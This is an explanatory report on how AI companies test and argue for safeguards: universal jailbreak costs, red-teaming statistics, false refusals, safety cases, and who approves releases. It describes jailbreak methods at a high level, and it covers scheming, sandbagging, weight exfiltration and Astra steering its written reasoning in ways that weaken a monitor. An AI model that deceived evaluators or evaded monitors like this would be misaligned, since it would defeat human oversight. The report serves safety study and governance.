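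FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found none against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI measured robustness by how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find one. It put the cost at more than $14,000 for each of those two models, if one exists at all. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and, according to the accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), about $278 for the next weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI therefore considers any model that fails its test insecure, but cautions that a model that passes may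 be insecure too.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The time its experts needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. They used a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to develop a new attack against the second. The institute expects that developing such an attack would take a novice far longer.

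The institute also found that the models it jailbroke gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This weakens Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks usually spoil the answers, at least when experts do the jailbreaking. Robustness also depends on the subject and the type of access. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with open weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A company that reports only on biology may be reporting its best result.

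Cyber misuse appears to be harder to guard against. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. Penligent, a security company, notes that OpenAI disclosed similar results for GPT-5.6. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Government experts thus repeatedly broke the GPT-5.6 generation before release, while FAR.AI's toolkit failed to break it afterward, so a claim that it is robust would have to specify the attacker.

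Expert hours may also become a poor measure, because AI can now do much of the work of finding jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that can produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic then compared its own automated red-teaming with the bounties it ran from April to September 2026 on its biological weapons classifiers. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 combinations. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

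Anthropic's update omits the scores, so readers can't tell how many of the 24 results were serious breaches. But if the system is as good as the update suggests, a company could use it to put each new classifier through a two-day test that is harder than a bounty. A capable attacker might eventually build something similar, and a defence that takes a skilled person 50 hours to break would then offer much less protection. Unlike Anthropic's own testers, the attacker would still have to avoid detection.

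### What a run of failures proves

Suppose attempts to break a safeguard are independent and each has the same probability of success, *p*. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a tester makes *n* attempts and all fail, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would make this result 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound very close to 3/*n*.

If each of the 3,000 hours in Anthropic's early study counted as one independent attempt, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the company banned the attacker after five attempts, the chance would fall to 0.5%. To get the same assurance against 1,000 attempts from testing alone, the company would need to see about 600,000 failed attempts in a row.

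Bans therefore reduce the risk greatly, provided that the company notices the attempts and the attacker cannot come back. Someone who opens 200 accounts and makes five attempts on each is back to 1,000 attempts. The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 20 people a year each made five attempts before being banned, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10% a year. All these figures use the highest success rate that is plausible given the test results. The true rate could be far lower, but only more testing can lower this upper bound.

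The same calculation shows why Ruiz and Okafor could not settle their disagreement. Ruiz put the chance that a whole campaign of misuse succeeds at one in 1,000, and Okafor put it at one in 20. If each of their thirty red-teamers counts as one failed campaign, the upper bound is just under 10%. Both estimates are below that, so the six weeks of testing rule out neither. Ruiz would need about 3,000 failed campaigns to show that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

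### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Attempts are not really independent, because attackers learn. In the public challenge, nobody answered all eight questions in less than 33 hours. If Anthropic had stopped every contestant at 30 hours, it would have recorded no universal jailbreaks, and the 3/*n* bound would have looked excellent. But the bound covers only attempts like those in the test, so it would not have shown what the same people would achieve in another 20 hours. Automated testing has a related problem, because a company learns much less from a hundred thousand variations on a few ideas than from a hundred thousand different ideas.

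Attackers also share jailbreaks. Once someone posts one that works, the success rate for everyone who copies it may jump from almost zero to almost one, and stay there until the company fixes the weakness. The speed of the fix then matters more than the original success rate. Anthropic tested its response on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, divided by date. After it trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The later attacks came from the same body of red-teaming as the earlier ones, so this is better evidence about repairing known weaknesses than about stopping new kinds of attack. Anthropic expects some future attacks to get around this method entirely.

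Tests may overstate or understate what real attackers could do. Contestants in the public challenge were told whether their answers were right, and they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question. A real novice would have no such help and might follow wrong instructions without knowing it. But the bounty that Anthropic offered in 2025 paid at most $26,000, or $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. That attracts skilled people who want to report a jailbreak, but a criminal group or a government could pay more to someone willing to keep quiet. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledged that the company may face attackers more sophisticated than its bounties can simulate.

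Records of real misuse help only a little in judging whether safeguards withstand persistent attempts. Anthropic (2026) described operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. Only one involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that fewer attackers had access to those models, that their safeguards deter attackers, or that Anthropic missed some cases.

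A company also has to check that its safeguards cover every route to the model, because red-teaming a classifier doesn't reveal where the classifier isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap began in the month when Anthropic first declared that it had met the ASL-3 standard. The added risk may have been modest, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public.

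### Whether any model can meet the standard

If "robust" means that no persistent attacker can succeed, the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that no released model qualifies. The standard would then effectively ban general access to any model above the threshold. Some people would welcome such a ban, but it is hard to reconcile with criteria that require a company to find and repair jailbreaks after release. Anthropic's interpretation fits that requirement better. Anthropic also benefits from this interpretation, and it settled on the details when it had a model ready to release.

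A standard can allow for some jailbreaks and still be one that a company could fail. For example, a company could commit in advance that five experts with $50,000 and 100 hours each will not get sustained help on most weapons questions, and that it will close any public jailbreak within two days. Reviewers could check both claims, and could argue beforehand about whether 100 hours is enough. Anthropic came close to this when it said it expected public jailbreaks one day in five to ten. But it said only that it would "consider costly remediations" if they turned out to be far more common, which is weaker than committing to withdraw the model.

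Anthropic removed the phrase "robust to persistent attempts" from its policy's requirements in the February 2026 rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead recommends that developers make a strong case that their restrictions are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The words "reliably" and "sustainably" make Anthropic's 2025 interpretation explicit, since restrictions can meet this standard even if a jailbreak works sometimes or for a few days.

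Anthropic still uses the old phrase in its roadmap, where it says it "hope[s] and expect[s]" that its protections will remain robust to persistent attempts. It adds that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Its promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones is easier to verify, but attackers keep improving, so a classifier could match the 2025 version in every test and still protect less than that version did in 2025.

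People who agree on which attacker to consider may still disagree about how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, which makes it harder to resolve disputes like the one over Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026.

### The cost of stricter filters

Any realistic standard for safeguards has to limit false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request. A company could stop nearly all biological misuse by refusing every question about biology, but students, doctors and researchers would then get no help with legitimate work. When Anthropic retrained its classifier against new jailbreaks in the test described above, false refusals on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. For every 1,000 harmless questions, the retrained classifier blocked 36 more, and for every 1,000 attacks,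 it stopped about 105 more.

In ordinary use, harmless questions vastly outnumber attacks, so a stricter filter can block many harmless questions for each additional attacker it catches. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from attackers. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless questions blocks about 10,000 a day. If a stricter setting doubles that rate and catches one more attacker, it also blocks about 10,000 more harmless questions. This could still be worthwhile if the attacker might have killed thousands of people, but probably not if they lacked most of the other things they needed.

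Companies can avoid blocking some legitimate work by giving vetted researchers access without the filters, though each exemption is another route an attacker might exploit. How much legitimate work the filters block also depends on the subject. The UK AI Security Institute observes that it may be easier to defend against misuse in areas with few harmless applications. Cybersecurity is difficult partly because a defender looking for a flaw in their own software may ask for the same thing as an intruder.

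Better technology can improve safety and reduce unnecessary refusals at the same time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. But companies still have to choose how strict to make any given classifier. Anthropic rejected the strictest interpretation of its standard partly because it judged that the drawbacks would be disproportionate to the benefits, but it did not estimate either. A company could make this choice easier to judge by testing the same classifier at several levels of strictness and publishing how many harmless requests it blocks and how long experts need to break it at each level.

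## The documents that argue safeguards are adequate

A company that knows how long its safeguards hold out against red-teamers must still argue that this is long enough. It does so in documents that its reviewers read when deciding whether to approve a release. Besides reporting test results, these documents must explain why the results make a catastrophe unlikely, and that explanation is usually easier to attack than the results.

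### What goes into the file

OpenAI pairs its Safeguards Report with a Capabilities Report, which presents the evidence on whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold.

Google assesses the residual risk and adds a safety case when a model reaches one of its main thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes the procedure for misuse risks. Staff develop the safety case while they are still working on the safeguards, so they can add a safeguard if they find a gap in the argument. A corporate governance body then reviews the safety case, and the model becomes generally available only if that body approves.

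Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic does not publish a report with every release, so it may be defending a deployment that has already happened. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

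A Risk Report must analyse the remaining risk and explain how Anthropic chose which threats to assess. Anthropic must also reconsider whether its decisions to approve internal deployments since the last report still seem reasonable. It must keep to the safeguards it describes or report the changes. The August 2026 report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's biological filters for contractors. The Next Web considered this gap more serious than the higher misalignment rating that led most news coverage.

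### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to AI developers and argues that they should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. The burden of proof falls on the developer, so a lack of evidence that the system is dangerous is not enough.

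The argument is structured as a tree. The top claim is the one the developer wants to establish, for example that novices cannot get sustained help with weapons from its model. It rests on sub-claims that would together make it true, such as that the filters block nearly all dangerous requests and that staff close any jailbreak within two days. Evidence supports each sub-claim. Red-teaming results, for instance, might support the one about filters, assuming the red-teamers are at least as skilled as real attackers.

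A defeater is a reason the argument could fail even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the red-teaming results might be correct, but some users might reach the model by a route that has no filters. The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, add a safeguard, or narrow the claim to the filtered routes. It can also leave the defeater unanswered and state that it accepts the remaining doubt.

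Safety cases for AI take two main forms. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm and argues that the safeguards will prevent it. Inability cases need less evidence about safeguards, but they become harder to defend as models improve. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer usually needs a control case.

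### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer. Its top claim is that the guarded model does not raise the expected harm of a given kind above a threshold, T. The developer has to state T as a number, such as deaths per year. None of the main company frameworks includes a numerical threshold of this kind.

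The developer first asks specialists to write a set of requests that an attacker would need the model to answer. Red-teamers then try to get answers to all of them. The developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained after each hour of work, and scores every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). This produces a curve for each red-teamer that shows how much help they got for a given amount of effort.

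Account bans would interrupt this test and make the curves erratic, so the developer measures them separately. It tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. To set the penalty, another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

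The next step converts time into risk. Specialists estimate how many people a year will make a serious attempt, *a*, and how much damage a successful attempt would do, *D*. They also estimate how long attackers persist before giving up, *f*(*t*), and the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds, *p*(*t*). The expected harm in a year is then:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the harm that deployment adds. Safeguards affect the result by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker with the unguarded model could get through *r* requests in time *r*/*Q*, where *Q* is the number of requests they make per day. If the red team needed an extra time *E*(*r*) to get past the safeguards for those requests, then:

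*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who keeps going reaches the same chance of success, but later, and many will have given up by then.

Suppose that 20 people a year make serious attempts, and that the red team found that safeguards triple the time everything takes. These invented figures show the effect:

| Attackers give up after | Attempts a year | Success rate, no model | Success rate, unguarded model | Success rate, guarded model |
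|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 8 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

With the guarded model, attackers need three months to do what would take one month without safeguards, so the success rate for those who give up after three months falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. Overall, the guarded model adds 0.018 successes a year, or one every 56 years, compared with one every 11 years for the unguarded model. If each success killed 10,000 people, the guarded model would add 180 deaths a year on average. That would exceed a threshold of 100 deaths a year, even though the safeguards removed about 80% of the added risk.

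The calculation also helps show where Ruiz and Okafor disagree. The total for the guarded model is one success every fifty years, which matches Ruiz's estimate. Okafor expected one a year, but the rate in the table is far lower than that even for a model with no safeguards. Okafor must therefore think that attackers are more numerous, more capable or more patient than assumed in the table, and another month of red-teaming would not settle any of those points.

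Safeguards may weaken after release, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer continue red-teaming and fix any problem within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To test whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. This result depends on attacks being slow, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. They also leave open the problem of threats that develop faster than a developer can respond. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in 2025 when it left short jailbreak sessions out of its main analysis.

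### How much of the case is judgement

To complete the safety case, the developer has to defend three broad claims. The first is that the model does not add significant risk by any other route. The second is that the risk by this route stays below T if the safeguards stay in place and staff follow the procedures. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place.

Red-teaming mainly tests the claim about this route, and its results count only if several other claims hold. The requests must be representative of what attackers would ask, and the model must behave in the test as it will in deployment. The red-teamers must also be more capable on average than the novices they stand in for. To support that last claim, Clymer and colleagues would hire people for their skill at evading safeguards, pay them large sums when they succeed, and exclude anyone with shares in the company.

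For many of the other claims, the evidence is "expert assessment" of whether other routes matter, whether the requests are representative and whether the figures in the risk calculation are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious. The calculation assumes, for example, a fixed number of attempts a year. If an easily available model leads twice as many people to try, the expected harm doubles. However, a developer that makes every assumption pessimistic will raise false alarms and restrict models that were safe enough.

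The claim that safeguards will stay in place has the weakest support. Clymer and colleagues base it on the developer's own commitments and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards. Neither rules out a failure like Anthropic's contractor gap, in which the filters did not run even though no outsider had removed them.

The case follows the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

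1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards working.
3. Gather evidence, and have third parties collect some of it or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement.

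The first step, setting requirements for the safeguards, takes more than restating a usage policy. A policy may forbid customers to carry out cyberattacks, but the developer has to turn that rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks before a test can show that they fail. The institute leaves developers to derive these requirements from their own frameworks and policies, so a developer with a weak framework can still make a well-documented case for weak safeguards. The institute also recommends sharing the final justification with third parties for criticism.

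### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report resembles a safety case, with numbered claims and sub-claims. It focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The threats it covers include sabotage of safety research and a model copying its own weights to outside computers.

| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
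| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment across many situations | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
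| 7 | Threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February. Much of the argument depends on claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities. These are the abilities a model would need to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to judge it. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, but that is little reassurance if models have these abilities, because they could use them to hide misalignment.

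Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3. Based on its experience with earlier models, it concludes that severe hidden misalignment is "unlikely". It reaches the same conclusion from its alignment assessment, the tests and investigations it uses to study a model's behaviour. Its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, and the way it trained the models in question, each support only "somewhat unlikely". Taking the four arguments together, Anthropic concludes that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

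Weak arguments can add up in this way if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts from even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of two "unlikely" arguments would by itself lower the chance to 20%, and each of two "somewhat unlikely" arguments to 30%. Multiplying the odds, 1/4 × 1/4 × 3/7 × 3/7, leaves a chance of about 1%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can hide its aims well enough to make all four arguments worthless. If it can, the reader is back at even odds, so the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 6%. About 5 of those 6 points come from the shared weakness, and a fifth argument with the same weakness would barely lower the total. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic's arguments do overlap. The arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both hold only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment, so both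 depend on claim 1.

When a catastrophe needs two things to go wrong, their probabilities are multiplied. If "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 5% and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means a 60% chance of prevention, the risk is 5% × 40%, or 2%. This works only if the 60% is the chance that safeguards prevent a catastrophe when the model is already misaligned. Anthropic seems to have allowed for that, because it rates the safeguards lower in claim 6 than in claim 5. But separate risks add up to more than any one of them, and five independent risks of 2% each give an almost 10% chance that at least one occurs. A reader therefore cannot tell from a list of "low" ratings whether the total risk is low.

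In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Mythos Preview model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", reasoning that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, treated the reliability of that assessment as an open question. It added that the question was not yet critical, because models as capable as Mythos Preview seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. This argument becomes weaker as models become more capable.

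Anthropic lists four limitations that could each undermine its argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine claim 1. They might recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the alignment assessment. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might also be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Publishing these limitations lets critics test them, but readers also need to know how much each one should raise the risk estimate.

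Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviews the assessment in that section. Any flaw Claude identifies is useful because people can check it themselves. Claude's agreement is much less useful, because if claim 1 were false, a misaligned Claude could endorse the argument for the same reason that it behaved well in tests. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that, once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence.

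### Evidence that readers cannot see

The public version of a Risk Report may leave out the evidence that matters most. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed text that it thought would increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. The first reason is hard to dispute, since an exact account of how a filter fails would help people defeat it. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason, because the company itself decides how much the public would benefit from seeing the text.

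Anthropic gave the removed text to an internal Stress-Testing Team. Its policy now requires it to disclose that each redaction exists and to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. But these employees work for Anthropic, and outsiders can check the hidden evidence only on Anthropic's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither.

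Voluntary disclosure has still revealed a good deal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of these reports but concluded that, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, the August one contained alarming information that the company did not have to publish.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months examining it for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They also read the company's safety framework and the model's documentation, but could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research.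 This matters because a company that relies on a safety case to release a model accepts any risk from gaps that exploratory research could leave for later work.

Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. It then argued from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. Lacking either would be enough to rule out such harm, but only if both are necessary.

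Barrett and colleagues disputed the claim that both abilities are necessary, which Google DeepMind had supported by arguing that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, however, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of an erroneous software deployment. Both events required only privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth.

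Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion at which the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts, which weakens the example. The reviewers used their own definition because Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the case. Google DeepMind could also object that both events were accidents, while a scheming model would have to keep people from stopping it. But the CrowdStrike outage is enough to refute the claim as worded.

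The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment. A deployed model might have tools or accumulated information that it lacked in the tests. Google DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

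Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable, and Barrett and colleagues concluded that the case therefore gave nobody a basis for accepting it. Few current AI safety cases would meet a standard this strict, and Barrett and colleagues attribute the gaps to the state of the field. They also praised the case for stating its argument more openly than most public justifications for releasing frontier models, and this openness allowed them to find its faults.

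### Countering the author's bias

Developers write their own safety cases, often while colleagues are waiting to launch the product. Even authors with no stake in the launch may look harder for evidence that supports their conclusion than for evidence against it. Outsiders would not necessarily write better cases, because they know the system less well. Barrett and colleagues had to write their own account of where Gemini might run and how it could cause harm, because Google DeepMind had not published one. They recommend that the developer keep writing the case and take responsibility for it.

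The reviewers' main remedy is to have critics try to show that the system is unsafe. They wrote three counter-cases, each a structured argument against part of the original case. In one, they argued that human oversight may fail because AI systems work faster than people can check them, and because tired or rushed staff come to trust automated results. A counter-case is harder to dismiss than a list of comments because the developer has to say which step is wrong. The reviewers also recommend that each critic identify the weakest points alone before discussing them or reading the developer's assessment, so that nobody adopts the first opinion they hear.

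Anthropic seeks internal feedback on weaknesses in its Risk Reports and sends it, along with the report, to the executives who approve the report. It does not promise to publish that feedback. If a company published its assumptions, outsiders could look for some of the same weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues put their risk calculation online so that anyone can change the inputs. A company could do the same, withholding the few figures that would help an attacker and marking which claims depend on them.

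Critics also need time. OpenAI released Astra two days after classifying it as Critical, while Barrett and colleagues needed three months for one round of review. A review that long would have to begin during development, with early drafts of the case, and continue as evidence came in.

### OpenAI's aspiration

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, but for now OpenAI calls those an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

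Nobody can yet derive from a model's weights everything it might do, whereas an engineer can calculate the load on a wing and then bend one until it breaks. Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify such a high-stakes decision, and that reviewers should also examine how the company develops and oversees its models. OpenAI's early guidelines partly meet this recommendation, since they cover operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents as well as technical safeguards. But if even a good safety case remains incomplete, its readers have to decide how much doubt to accept.

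## Who makes the decision inside AI companies

At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives decide how much doubt to accept. Specialists write the case for release, and advisers comment on it but cannot stop a release by themselves. At Google, an "appropriate governance function" makes the decision, but the company's framework does not specify who belongs to it.

### The approval chains

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
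|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Staff experts write the Risk Report | Staff write the Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
| Advises | Internal reviewers, whose feedback accompanies the report | The Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation |
| Approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
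| Can overrule | The board | The board |
| Hears of the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide together whether to release a model. The officer can therefore in principle hold up a release that the chief executive wants. Anthropic ordinarily only has to inform its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. If the decision depends on an argument from marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve it.

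The extra approval requirement gives people outside the management team a say when Anthropic relies on rivals' conduct to justify a release. But the people who write and approve the Risk Report decide how much the argument depends on marginal risk. If they describe rivals' models as one supporting consideration among several, they may not need the extra approval. The Trust could respond to a decision it disliked by electing different directors, but that would probably take much longer than a release.

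OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as a cross-functional team of the company's safety leaders. Leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation and, under the framework, can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a launch by failing to reach a view. OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article.

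The board committee has more formal power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds allowed the release. A board may still find such powers hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

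Google's arrangement is harder to assess because the current version of its framework does not specify who approves a response to a dangerous capability. The February 2025 version gave three internal councils as examples of bodies that might do so. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) reserves the final decision for the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who receive a written recommendation. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gave the decision to an unnamed "leadership team" that could approve a release, ask for more testing or demand further safeguards.

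### How OpenAI approved Astra

OpenAI published a good deal about how it came to rate Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and then release it. It issued its first warning on 7 August 2026, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had paused until new security requirements were in place. OpenAI did not say who approved the restart, although it already suspected that Astra had reached the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development.

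The evidence for the Critical rating was strong but mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to carry out the browser attack in the expert-led trials. Experts then found that the test browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. In a second trial, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

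Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened targets, so Irregular's results could have supported the lower rating. OpenAI chose the more cautious Critical rating, which committed it to stronger safeguards and delayed parts of its work.

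To prevent severe harm, OpenAI required the safeguards to stop malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra's help, and to contain Astra if it took harmful actions that nobody had requested. For misuse, the company considered three catastrophes in particular: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial or other critical systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars.

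One measured part of the automated red-teaming used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. It helped OpenAI search for new kinds of jailbreak. The search found some that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt.

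The protection against Astra's own misbehaviour had more obvious gaps. OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes. For some requests, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation. It also relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which Astra can control much better than Sol could. When testers told the models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), compared with 16.1% for Sol.

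OpenAI accepted these weaknesses because Astra was better behaved than Sol, but said it would not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that a model is aligned. It did not specify the limit when it made that promise. A future advisory group could therefore disagree with leadership about whether a model had exceeded the limit, and outsiders could not tell who was right.

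On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In the same announcement, it said a new wave of red-teaming was still under way, but it did not specify a result that would change its conclusion. By the release on 3 September, it had carried out new rounds of automated testing. The announcement makes the testing look like a check on a decision OpenAI had already made, though the company may have been right that two more days of results were unlikely to matter, given how much testing it had already done.

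In the system card's section on safeguards, OpenAI wrote that its internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for release. This suggests that the group and leadership agreed. The passage does not state whether the group was unanimous or proposed conditions, which executive made the decision, or whether the board committee examined it before launch.

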